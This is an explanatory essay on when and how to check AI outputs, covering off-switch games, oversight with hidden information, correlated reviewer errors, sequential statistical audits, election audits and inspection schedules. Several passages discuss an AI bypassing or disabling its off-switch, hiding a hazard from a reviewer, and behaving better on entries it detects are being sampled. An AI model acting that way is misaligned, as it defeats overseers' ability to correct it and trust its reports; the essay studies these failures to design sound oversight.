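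An overconfident robot therefore undervalues its reviewer. Suppose it gives a 99% chance to the good outcome when the true chance is still 70%. By its own calculation, a reviewer adds 0.2 − 10.1e, so it would bypass anyone who errs more than 2% of the time. A reviewer who errs 5% of the time would in fact add 5.35. But a robot can also be right to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful.

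### Objections to the game

In the original game, the robot learns about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that an AI might not value learning and, even if it did, might not be certain that deferring would teach it what people prefer.

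The game also assigns no value to the person's attention. If each question takes attention worth k, the robot should ask only if 6 − 13e is greater than k. When one person has many proposals to review, k includes the value of reviewing the others instead. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use human oversight if capacity is limited.

### Errors the reviewer cannot see

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a user's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code works on only one of them. The user knows which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are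 equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks and the user knows only her own version, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Her review of the old code makes the result worse, even though she reasons perfectly, because she can't see which code the assistant has. If the assistant could tell her, she would choose correctly every time and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

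Garber and colleagues prove that if the person's observations add nothing to the AI's, there is a best plan in which the AI never asks her, and that if the AI's observations add nothing to hers, there is a best plan in which it always asks. Between these extremes, more information never lowers the result the two can achieve together, but giving the person more information can make the AI defer to her less often under the best plan.

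Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case in which the reviewer can't see the hazard. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The grasp is worth 430 to the floor operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors can detect the weak bracket, but the operator can't read them. She puts the chance of a weak bracket at 30%, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If the robot asks her, she looks, sees nothing new and lets it proceed. A perfect warning would be worth 0.3 × 840 = 252, but her review is worth nothing, and asking her reduces the payoff by 100.

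The review becomes valuable if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then learns from the question that there is a hazard she couldn't see, and she stops the grasp. In Tong's example, the robot is only 50% sure that the operator has these priorities, and the arrangement still gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. She could also learn to distrust the robot from the results of earlier grasps. But the warning works in this model because the robot and the operator have the same goal. If the robot had something to gain by hiding the hazard, its silence would no longer mean the shelf was safe.

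### When the reviewer and the system fail together

A reviewer can be accurate on average and still miss a particular system's errors. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 95% of invoices correctly. If its mistakes are independent of the invoice system's, it correctly reads about 95% of the entries that system got wrong. But if both misread the same faded stamps, and these account for 80% of the invoice system's errors, the reviewer can catch at most 20% of them. A $3 check then breaks even only when the invoice system's error rate is at least 15%, up from about 3.2%.

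Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate error rates for nine AI workers that vote on a yes-or-no question. Each worker errs 20% of the time in ordinary cases and 80% of the time in the 10% of cases where they share a flawed piece of evidence. Without a check, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases. A verifier that errs 2% of the time in both situations would reduce this to 2% if it decided every case. But if the verifier relies on the same evidence and is always wrong when that evidence is flawed, checking every case produces an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%, slightly worse than no check.

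Even this verifier is worth using when the vote is five to four, because the majority is then wrong 26% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the verifier. At six to three, the majority is wrong 11.2% of the time, so the verifier no longer helps. Using the verifier only on five-to-four votes, about 8% of cases, lowers the overall error rate to 10.39%.

Checking the closest votes first can leave more errors than checking at random. If workers err 90% of the time when they share bad evidence, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, because agreement often reflects a shared mistake. Krishnamaneni and Kurni compare ways of choosing which 24% of cases to check, using a verifier that errs 2% of the time whether or not the workers share bad evidence. Checking the closest votes leaves 9.98% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.41% for random checks and 6.73% for checking the cases with the largest expected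 benefit. These are exact calculations on a simple model, and they don't show how often real AI systems share bad evidence.

In Bui and Mai's multiple-choice test, the original answers were wrong 214 times. The two reviewers described above, which were right on about 80% of questions when working alone, corrected only 46% and 43% of those errors. If their mistakes had been independent of the original model's, they should have corrected close to 80%. Part of the gap may come from the reviewers reading the original model's answer and justification before deciding, and the study can't separate this from a shared tendency to fail on the same questions. The test also used questions on which models often disagree, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

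The overlap was much greater in the Singapore reports, where the two methods gave the same wrong figure in at least 35 of 48 cases. Both figures came from the same model's work, and copying its latest calculation couldn't help when that calculation used the wrong statistic. The researchers found the errors by recomputing the results from the original electricity data. A company can similarly make a check useful again by giving the reviewer evidence that the system didn't supply.

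### Checks that don't represent the rest

A reviewer can learn about unchecked outputs from checked ones only if the two are linked. Suppose 8,000 of the invoices are typed and 2,000 are handwritten, and she samples only typed ones. If the system's error rates on the two kinds are unrelated, she learns nothing about the handwritten invoices, even if she finds 300 correct entries. For the same reason, a vendor's test results may be of little use to a customer. Lonkar warns that synthetic documents may not resemble real ones, and that invoices from one supplier aren't necessarily independent observations. A reviewer may therefore learn much less from 300 entries from three suppliers than from 300 entries from a hundred suppliers.

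The system may also behave differently when someone is checking it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that some AI models can recognise when they are being tested. Suppose the invoice system could detect which entries the reviewer would sample, and got 1% of those wrong but 6% of the others. She would learn nothing about the others from her sample, because she would see the same results whatever their error rate was.

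The sample would also do harm if she treated it as representative. A reviewer with a uniform prior would check the whole pile for $30,000 if she couldn't take a sample. If she checks 300 entries and finds three errors, her average estimate of the error rate falls to 1.3% and she accepts the other 9,700 unchecked. The company then loses about $59,000, including the cost of the sample. The theorem doesn't rule out this loss because she has misinterpreted the observation. She can avoid this particular problem by choosing her sample at random from the real entries after the system has finished them, when it can no longer treat them differently.

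### Too late, or without authority

A reviewer may notice every error and still be unable to prevent the loss. If payments leave the company's account at noon and nobody can recover them, checking the entries that afternoon has no correction value. The check still has learning value if the same system will enter tomorrow's invoices and someone can change how the company treats them. If this was the last batch of invoices, the check is worthless. Lonkar therefore says a company should evaluate, among other things, the reviewer's authority to override the system, and doesn't accept a human checkpoint alone as evidence of safety.

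Authority can be added to the off-switch game by supposing that the robot acts by default and that the reviewer's order to stop takes effect in time with probability v. With the same payoffs as before, her review adds

7(1 − ve) − 6[1 − v(1 − e)] − 1 = v(6 − 13e).

| Chance that her order takes effect | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 30% of the time | Errs 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
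| 50% | 2.35 | 1.05 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 4.7 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

The table distinguishes reviews that are worthless now from decisions that no review could improve. In the top row, even an excellent reviewer adds nothing, but the decision still has an EVPI of 6. A company could reasonably pay up to 4.7 per action for a delay that gave a reviewer with a 10% error rate time to intervene. With the $40 invoice errors and $3 checks, by contrast, giving the reviewer more authority would gain nothing.

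Because v and 6 − 13e are multiplied, fixing only one problem may not help. Training a reviewer whose orders always arrive too late does not help until the company also gives her more time. If a reviewer errs half the time, giving her more authority, so that her chance of stopping the robot rises from 50% to 100%, doubles the expected loss from 0.25 to 0.5.

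## Stopping on a statistical guarantee

Every rule so far requires the invoice reviewer to know the loss from an escaped error and to have a prior for the error rate. A company may not know either one, and its auditors and customers may reject any figures it offers. Another family of rules uses neither the loss nor the prior, so these rules are the same whether an escaped error costs $1 or $1 million. The reviewer chooses a tolerable error rate and a confidence level, and she stops once her checks show, at that confidence level, that the true rate is below the one she chose.

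### Certificates without a single error

Suppose each entry is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n randomly chosen entries are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer wants to certify that the error rate is below a limit p*, and accepts a risk of at most δ that a system at or above the limit will pass. She then needs n correct entries in a row, where

(1 − p*)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p*).

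For a limit of 3% and a risk of 5%, the formula gives 98.4, so 99 clean checks certify an error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. A limit of 1% takes 299 checks and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, roughly 3 divided by the limit in each case. Engineers use the same formula to work out how many miles a driverless car must cover without a crash.

The 95% means that a system that gets 3% or more of its entries wrong has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It isn't the probability that this system's error rate is below 3%, because that probability also depends on the reviewer's prior. A reviewer with a uniform prior would reach a 95% probability after 98 correct entries, almost the same number as the test requires. With the Beta(1, 49) prior, she would reach it after 50.

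Good systems often fail this test. A system that gets only 1% of entries wrong has a 37% chance of producing 99 correct ones in a row. A plan that allows one error needs 157 checks, and one that allows two needs 208. The reviewer has to choose her plan in advance. If she instead starts a fresh run of 99 checks after every error, she will eventually certify almost any system.

The formula also assumes that she notices every error. If she notices only 80% of them, a true rate of 3% looks like 2.4% to her, and she needs 124 clean checks instead of 99.

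An auditor can use a pilot to set the number of checks before the real test begins. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, do this for customers who suspect that a service sells access to one AI model but passes some requests to a cheaper one. The auditor requests random numbers and strings, which each model produces in recognisable patterns, and uses a pilot on known models to find how many requests would expose a substitute. As in the formula above, that number rises logarithmically as the tolerated chance of a miss falls, and is roughly inversely proportional to the share of diverted requests. When 30% of requests were diverted, the method detected the diversion 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. These figures cover only pairs of models that were different enough to tell apart.

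### Wald's test between two rates

Wald's inspection scheme, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two error rates. Suppose the reviewer wants to accept a system that gets 1% of entries wrong and reject one that gets 5% wrong, with a 5% risk of a mistake in either direction. After each entry, she updates the ratio of the probability of her results at a 5% error rate to their probability at a 1% error rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each correct entry multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each error multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. She rejects the system when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

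If every entry is correct, she accepts after n checks, where

(0.95/0.99)ⁿ ≤ 1/19, which gives n = 72.

Each error cancels out about 39 correct entries, and two errors within the first eight checks are enough to reject. On average, she needs about 110 checks if the true rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%. A plan with the same two risks but a fixed sample size would need 181 checks.

The table compares these counts with those from the invoice example.

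| Rule | Correct entries in a row before she stops |
|---|---|
| One-step value rule | 16 |
| Full value recursion | Between 61 and 106 |
| Wald's test, 1% against 5% | 72 |
| Certificate of a rate below 3% at 95% | 99 |
| Limit at which even the exact rate isn't worth a check | 192 |

Wald's test needs fewer checks than the certificate because it only has to rule out an error rate of 5%. A system with a 3% error rate would still produce 72 correct entries in a row about 11% of the time. The one-step rule gives a low figure, 16, because it counts only the next check. The figure of 192 is high because it is an upper bound.

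Both guarantee-based counts fall within the range for the full recursion, but only because of the numbers in this example. With 100,000 invoices, the ceiling rises from 192 to 259 checks, while the certificate still takes 99. With 100 invoices, the certificate takes only 63 checks because she is sampling a large part of the pile, but the ceiling falls to 53. She would therefore keep checking after more information had stopped being worth its cost.

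### Why repeated looks break a confidence interval

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for one look at a sample whose size doesn't depend on the results. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 3%, and a reviewer will stop once she can conclude with 95% confidence that it is lower. She can stop after 99 checks with no errors, 157 with at most one, or 208 with at most two. Used alone, each of these plans has just under a 5% chance of leading her to that false conclusion. If she tries them in turn as the sample grows, the chance is 4.9% after the first look, 7.5% after the second and 9.3% after the third. If she could continue forever, she would be certain to reach the false conclusion eventually.

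This is consistent with Raiffa's view that a reviewer can look as often as she likes, because Raiffa was concerned with the posterior, which depends only on the prior and the results. If the systems she reviews vary as her prior describes, 95% of those she gives a 95% chance of being good will be good, however often she looked. The frequentist guarantee has to hold for each individual system, including a bad one that her prior made unlikely, and repeated looks do raise the risk for such a system.

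### Betting against the hypothesis

An anytime-valid method gives a guarantee that holds however often she looks and whenever she stops. The usual construction is a bet. Suppose the reviewer wants to refute the hypothesis that at least 3% of entries are wrong. She starts with $1 of play money and, before each check, stakes a fraction f of what she has on the entry being correct. The odds are fair at an error rate of exactly 3%:

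- if the entry is correct, she multiplies her money by 1 + f × 3/97;
- if it is wrong, she multiplies it by 1 − f.

If the hypothesis is true, her bets are fair or unfavorable, so her money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If she does reach $20, she can stop and declare with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%. This guarantee holds even if she looks at her total after every check, pauses for a week or changes her mind about when to stop, as long as she places each bet before she sees the result.

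If she stakes everything each time (f = 1), she reaches $20 after 99 correct entries, the same number as in the zero-error certificate, but a single error bankrupts her. If she stakes two-thirds each time, she needs 147 correct entries when there are no errors, which is 48 more, but she can continue after an error. She loses two-thirds of her money with each error and can win it back with about 54 more correct entries. Staking two-thirds is the best choice if the true error rate is 1%, and it gives the same running ratio as Wald's test of 1% against 3%.

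Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, use such bets to monitor a machine-learning system on several streams of data at once, such as a medical model that reads X-rays and other kinds of scan. Suppose there are ten independent streams and the bettor has turned $1 into $2 on each. Multiplying the ten sums gives $1,024, well above $20, while their average is only $2. If one stream has reached $300 and the other nine have fallen to 50 cents each, the product is only about 59 cents, but the average is about $30. Multiplying therefore detects a problem faster when many streams are slightly bad, and averaging does so when only one is very bad. Bharti and colleagues construct a test that performs well in both cases.

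They bet against the hypothesis that the system works as intended, so a bettor who reaches $20 raises an alarm. If she raises no alarm, that doesn't certify the system, because she may have too little data. The invoice reviewer bets against the hypothesis that the system is bad, and she keeps checking unless she reaches $20. The choice of hypothesis therefore determines whether the system gets the benefit of the doubt when there is little evidence.

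### Adding AI judgements to human audits

A supervisor often has cheap AI judgements of every output and can afford human checks of only some. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine the two without having to trust the AI. For each output, let f be the AI-based prediction of the human label, π the probability that a person audits the output, and Y the label that the person would give. In the basic version of the correction, the supervisor records

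f + (Y − f)/π if a person audits it, and f if not.

Suppose f is 0.9, the true label is 0 and the chance of an audit is 20%. The recorded value is −3.6 with an audit and 0.9 without one, so the average is 0.2 × (−3.6) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0, the correct label. Bad predictions therefore make the estimate noisier without biasing it. The supervisor then bets against every possible value of the overall average, drops each value once the bet against it reaches $20, and stops when the remaining values span a narrow enough range.

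The method also uses earlier audits to set each output's chance of being audited, which is higher when the human label is harder to predict. In a simulation, auditing the outputs on which AI judges were most uncertain worked about as well as auditing at random, and auditing those on which the judges disagreed worked markedly worse.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They measured how often a DeepSeek model agreed with the human choice, which was about 62% of the time. The method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. For a range of the same width, it needed 15% fewer labels when the task was judging the political leaning of news articles and 17% fewer when it was identifying misinformation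 in headlines.

Allowing reviewers to stop at any time makes the range wider. In a simulation with about 2,000 human labels, the anytime-valid range was 5.4 points wide on average, compared with 3.4 points for an interval computed once at the end. The guarantee assumes that the outputs keep coming from the same population and that the human labels contain no mistakes.

### Auditing elections

Election officials use this kind of test to check machine counts against paper ballots. A risk-limiting audit, as Stark (2022) defines it, has a known maximum chance, called the risk limit, of leaving a wrong outcome uncorrected. Auditors draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot.

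The simplest and most widely tried method, BRAVO, is based on Wald's test. Suppose the machines gave the winner 55% of the votes in a two-candidate race. The auditors compare this result with a tie. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the evidence by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. With a 5% risk limit, the auditors stop when the product reaches 20. If the reported share is right, they need about 600 ballots on average, compared with about 40 for a 70% share and about 15,000 for a 51% share. In a large election, these numbers hardly depend on how many people voted.

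The audit certifies the winner rather than the machines' error rate, so it can end early even if the machines misread thousands of ballots, as long as the right candidate clearly won. A value-of-information rule likewise ignores errors that can't change a decision. But the auditors don't consider how much harm a wrong winner would do, so with the same risk limit, a village council contest gets the same protection as a presidential one.

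Stark notes that BRAVO can't handle sampling without replacement, which some laws require. BRAVO also doesn't use the machine's record of each ballot, though comparing that record with the paper usually takes fewer ballots. In November 2019, San Francisco piloted software for such comparisons that Stark and several colleagues had developed. A more recent example, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), gives each comparison a discrepancy between −2 and 2 votes and tests whether the reported winner could have lost. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) extends the betting method to parliaments by multiplying the evidence from different seats.

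All of these methods require trustworthy original records. The Carter Center's guide for election observers, which Fryklund drafted, says that a risk-limiting audit requires paper ballots and a complete chain of custody. The invoice reviewer likewise needs the original invoices.

### Recall targets in document screening

Lawyers who search a company's files for evidence, and medical researchers who search for studies, often stop when they have found a required share of all the relevant documents, called a recall target. They can't observe this share directly, because they don't know how many relevant documents remain unread. One solution is to draw a random sample first and use the relevant documents in it as markers. The reviewers then read the collection in order of predicted relevance and see how soon the markers turn up.

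In the simplest version, reviewers stop when they have found every marker. With r markers, the chance of stopping before recall reaches 95% is 0.95ʳ. This is the zero-error formula again, and it gives 59 markers for 95% confidence. For 99% recall with 99% confidence, reviewers need 459 markers, and a small collection may not contain that many relevant documents.

In *A Simulation Study Assessing a Stopping Rule*, Dolin, Langford and colleagues (2024) tested a rule of this type on six completed medical reviews, with 2,000 simulations of each. With targets of 95% recall and 95% confidence, the rule typically saved 32–38% of the screening in the two largest collections, which had about 3,000 and 3,800 records. It saved 10–15% in the two middle-sized ones and less than 10% in the two smallest. With both targets at 99%, it saved less than 10% even in the largest. Reaching the last few percent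 of recall takes a lot of screening, and the screeners have to do it whether or not another study could change the review's conclusion, which is why a certified rule did so badly in Fletcher and Stevenson's comparison.

### Stopping AI evaluations early

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released optstop, a tool for ending test runs early. Evaluators usually give a model each task a fixed number of times, even if the score settles early. With optstop, they stop when the score is precise enough or when more runs would barely improve its precision.

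The tool computes a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated posterior probability, 97% by default. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested it with a target width of five percentage points in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. The models completed all the planned runs while the tool recorded when it would have stopped. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and 81% on average. Scores at the stopping points differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. The savings were smallest for middling scores, where results vary most. Evaluations planned with fewer attempts per task have fewer runs to save.

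A rule that stops once the interval is narrow enough can miss rare successes. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task once in 200 attempts. In a simplified calculation with a uniform prior, the 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide after 68 failures in a row, so the evaluator would stop. The model has a 71% chance of failing all 68 attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that a single rare success can be exactly what a test is meant to find, so its tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The tool treats the interval as five times its actual width, which in the simplified calculation raises the number of failures needed from 68 to 348 and cuts the chance of missing the skill to about 17%.

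The nine settings didn't test this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. They therefore give little evidence of how much the tool would save, or miss, in a search for rare dangerous abilities. Pilditch examined the safeguard separately.

The tool also gives a weaker guarantee than an anytime-valid method. It ensures that the interval is narrow, but the interval may not contain the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time. Since the target is an interval width, an evaluator who only wants to know whether a model scores above 50% may continue well after the answer is clear.

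### How much auditing saves the most work

The audits a supervisor uses to justify skipping checks also take up reviewers' time. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studies this trade-off in payment fraud. A model scores each transaction, and low-scoring transactions pass automatically only if random audits have certified that less than 2% of them are fraudulent. People review everything else. In a simulation on 334,125 online payments, with audit results arriving three days late, total human review varied as follows.

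| Share of transactions audited at random | Total share reviewed by people |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At an audit rate of 5%, the audits supplied too little evidence, so more transactions stayed with the reviewers. Above 10%, the audits took more work than they saved. At 30%, the total reviewed could not have fallen below 30% of transactions, however good the model was.

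On one day, for example, 6,643 audits of low-scoring transactions had so far found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. After an allowance for testing many thresholds on many days, the upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. The system therefore approved 2,777 transactions and left 490 to reviewers, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. In total, they reviewed 798 transactions, or 24.4% of the day's total. Fraud made up 1.48% of the approved transactions.

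When audit results were immediate, a 20% audit rate, rather than 10%, required the fewest reviews on two other datasets, European card payments and Bitcoin transactions. Deng simulated the audits and their delays, and the data contain no real reviewers' decisions. The study weighs the value of escaped frauds against the cost of review in a separate calculation, but its comparison of audit rates counts only reviews. The rate that requires the fewest reviews may therefore not have the lowest total cost.

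Old evidence makes a certificate harder to get. If the reviewer thinks the invoice system's error rate may have risen by one percentage point since her checks, she must show that it was below 2% then to certify that it is below 3% now. That takes 149 clean checks instead of 99. If it may have risen by three points, no number of old checks is enough.

### Guarantees or values

A statistical guarantee is easier to defend to someone who doesn't share the reviewer's beliefs. A losing candidate has no reason to accept an election official's prior, but can verify that the ballots were drawn at random and that the auditors followed the rule. A company's customers can also check a certificate without knowing what an error costs the company.

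But someone still has to choose the limit and the confidence level, and these choices take the place of the cost of an error and the cost of a check, which the guarantee leaves out. Suppose a company certifies every system at 3%, including one whose escaped errors cost $1,000 each. After 99 correct entries, the reviewer with the Beta(1, 49) prior estimates the error rate at 0.67%. She would expect to lose about $66,000 by trusting the other 9,901 entries, while checking them would cost about $30,000. Under the company's rule she stops here, even though she expects stopping to cost more than twice as much as continuing. Deng found a related problem in the card payments. Fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the transactions approved, and the guarantee covered only the share of transactions.

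Guarantees also require the most checks when the decision matters least. If the invoice system gets 2.9% of entries wrong, trusting all 10,000 saves at most $1,000 compared with checking them all. The reviewer would need about 170,000 checks on average to certify that the error rate is below 3%, even with the best possible bets. A value-of-information rule would let her stop much earlier, because she loses little by choosing wrongly near break-even.

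Value-of-information rules fail when the prior is badly wrong. They failed for the reviewer who took her prior, Beta(1, 499), from an earlier version's record and checked nothing. A rule based on a statistical guarantee would have required her to check some outputs, whatever her prior.

The two approaches are related. Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020) present results that unify risk-limiting and Bayesian election audits for two-candidate contests, although people had thought of the two kinds of audit as fundamentally different. The invoice reviewer can combine the approaches by using her prior to size her bets. If she spreads her first dollar over the error rates below 3% in proportion to her Beta(1, 49) prior, she reaches $20 after 134 correct entries. With the overconfident Beta(1, 499) prior, she reaches it after 105. A good prior gets her the certificate sooner, and the certificate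 remains valid even if the prior is bad. With the new version's 6% error rate, she would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If she didn't reach it, she would check the whole pile, which would cost $30,000 instead of the $60,000 she lost by trusting her prior.

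## Monitoring an autonomous system that may change

The invoice pile stays the same while the reviewer works through it, so what she learned on Monday still holds on Friday. But if the system enters new invoices every day, its error rate can change between checks. The vendor may replace the AI model, the company may start using the system for expense claims, or a new supplier may send handwritten invoices. The reviewer therefore has to keep checking the system and decide how often to do it.

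### How evidence ages

Suppose the reviewer started with the Beta(1, 49) prior and has since seen 1,000 correct entries. If nothing has changed, the EVPI for the next 10,000 entries is practically zero. If the vendor then replaces the model and she counts each old check as a tenth of a new one, her 1,000 checks count as 100, and the EVPI rises to about $69. If she thinks the new model has nothing in common with the old one, she gives the old checks no weight, and the EVPI returns to $4,361. She has to choose the weight by judging how alike the two versions are, because she can't work that out from the old checks.

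Evidence about a system's error rate also goes out of date when there is no visible change. Suppose the system gets either 1% or 6% of entries wrong. Each day it has a 1% chance of switching from the low rate to the high one and a 2% chance of switching back, so in the long run it spends a third of its time at the high rate. The reviewer must decide whether to trust or check a batch of 10,000 entries made today, and someone offers her a perfectly accurate report of the rate on some earlier day.

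| Age of the report | Chance of the 6% rate today if the report says 6% | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 100% | $10,000 |
| 10 days | 82% | $7,082 |
| 30 days | 60% | $3,344 |
| 60 days | 44% | $676 |
| 76 days | Just under 40% | $0 |

At 76 days the report still carries some information, but she would trust the batch whatever the report's result. Grum (1977), in *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, calls this loss of value "perishing" and argues that it is inevitable for any knowledge expressed as a probability distribution. For systems that switch between states at random, Grum uses the largest transient eigenvalue as a benchmark for the speed of perishing. Here it is 0.97, so an old report's influence on today's probabilities shrinks by 3% each day.

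A reviewer who knows when she must next make a decision can check the system just before then. But outside events trigger many decisions at unpredictable times. Grum shows that, under certain conditions, the best policy in that case is to refresh the information at regular intervals.

### The best interval between checks

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of a per day, and each day that a failure goes unnoticed costs d. A check costs c and reveals whether the system has failed. If the supervisor checks every T days, she spends c/T per day on checks. A failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, a standard step in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*. The total cost per day is therefore about

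c/T + a · d · T/2.

Lengthening the interval slightly saves c/T² on checks and adds ad/2 in losses. The two are equal when

T = √(2c/(ad)).

If a check costs $50, the failure rate is 0.01 per day and an unnoticed failure loses $400 per day, the best interval between checks is √(100/4), or five days. The supervisor then spends an average of $10 a day on checks and loses an average of $10 a day to unnoticed failures. Checking every ten days, or every two and a half, would raise the total from $20 to $25 a day. Checking every day would raise it to $52 a day.

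Because of the square root, a rough estimate of the failure rate is often good enough. If the true rate is four times her estimate, she checks half as often as she should and pays 25% more than necessary.

The square-root formula is a simple case of a model that Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published in 1963. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, list its assumptions: only a check can reveal a failure, each check is perfect, takes no time and doesn't harm the system, and the process ends when the supervisor finds the failure. The model allows any pattern of failure times, and in general the supervisor finds the best schedule by trial and error. She picks a time for the first check, calculates the later ones from it, and adjusts the first if the gaps between checks grow or become negative. Her starting guess for the first check is the time when the expected loss since the start equals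 the cost of a check. When the failure rate is small and constant, the square-root formula gives this time.

For a machine that wears out, the gaps between checks should shrink. In one of Kaio and Osaki's examples, the first check comes after 123 units of time, and the next three follow at gaps of 77, 70 and 67. Schedules from three simpler methods cost at most half a percent more than the best schedule.

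*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* introduced one such method in 1974. It treats checks as a continuous flow whose density can vary over time. In effect, the supervisor applies the square-root formula with the current failure rate. This suits software, which is often most likely to fail just after an update. If the rate is 0.04 per day in the first week and 0.01 afterwards, she should check every two and a half days at first and then every five.

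If her checks can miss failures, she should check more often. When each check has an independent 80% chance of detecting a failure, a failure lasts for 0.75 intervals on average instead of 0.5, and the best interval falls from five days to 4.1. Checking more often doesn't help with failures that the checks can never detect.

*Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* relaxes another assumption, that failures stay hidden until someone looks. Suppose customers always complain s days after a failure. Without checks, the company loses 0.01 × $400 × s, or $4s, per day. The best schedule of checks costs $20 per day, so checking is worthwhile only if failures would otherwise stay hidden for more than five days. In this approximation, that threshold always equals the best interval between checks.

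### Sheridan's model of a drifting process

Barlow and colleagues' system is either working or broken. In Sheridan's 1970 model, the process drifts, and the supervisor resets its controls each time she looks. Let x be the state of the process, u the control setting and V(x, u) the worth per day of having setting u in state x. If her last look showed x₀, then t days later she knows only the probabilities P(x | x₀, t), which spread out as t grows. The best she can expect at that point, averaged over what the last look may have shown, is

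v(t) = Σ P(x₀) · maxᵤ Σₓ P(x | x₀, t) · V(x, u).

This is the pre-posterior method again, with time added. As her uncertainty grows, v(t) falls. A look costs c, and she chooses the interval T that gives the highest average net worth per day:

(1/T) · [∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt − c].

The best interval T between checks ends when the process's daily value, v(T), has fallen to the average the reviewer's whole plan earns per day, after subtracting the cost of checks.

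Suppose an automated system orders stock to match demand, which drifts at random. Being x units off costs x² dollars per day, and the average squared error grows by 4 for every day since the last look. The expected daily loss is then $4 after one day, $8 after two and $20 after five. If a look costs $50, the best interval is again five days. This is no coincidence. In the earlier example, too, the expected daily loss grew by ad, or $4, for each day since the last check, and the best interval depends only on that growth and the cost of a look. (People do not follow such a schedule closely. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, an experiment with a similar squared-error loss, they departed from the best strategy in consistent ways.)

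### Noticing that something has changed

A reviewer usually has some evidence between full checks, such as complaints, logs or a small sample of outputs. Suppose the invoice system makes 500 entries a day and the reviewer checks 20 of them at random. The error rate starts at 1%, but each day there is a 1% chance that it jumps to 6% and stays there until someone investigates and repairs the system. An investigation takes time, so she doesn't want to order one after every error.

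Pollock and Alden (1995), in *Machine Monitoring Using Probability Thresholds and System Operating Characteristics*, study this choice for factory machines, building on a Bayesian rule by Albert Shiryaev. The supervisor keeps track of the odds R that the change has already happened. If a is the chance of a change each day and L is the probability of today's result after a change divided by its probability before one, then

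Rₙ = L · (Rₙ₋₁ + a)/(1 − a).

The term in a represents ageing and raises the odds every day, regardless of the sample results. For the invoice system, L is 0.35 if all 20 entries are correct, 2.2 if one is wrong and 14 if two are wrong.

After many days without an error, the probability that the system has changed settles at 0.56%. Another day without an error doesn't lower it, because the system could also have changed that day. An error then raises the probability to 3.4%, and a second error the next day raises it to 9.3%. Two errors on the same day would have raised it from 0.56% to 18%. The reviewer investigates when the probability first reaches a threshold she has chosen. Pollock and Alden note that if a change is equally likely on every day, no other rule detects it sooner on average for the same rate of false alarms.

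Without samples, the probability of a failure rises with time, so the rule becomes a schedule of checks. In the earlier example, that probability is 4.9% after five days, so checking every five days is the same as investigating whenever it reaches 4.9%.

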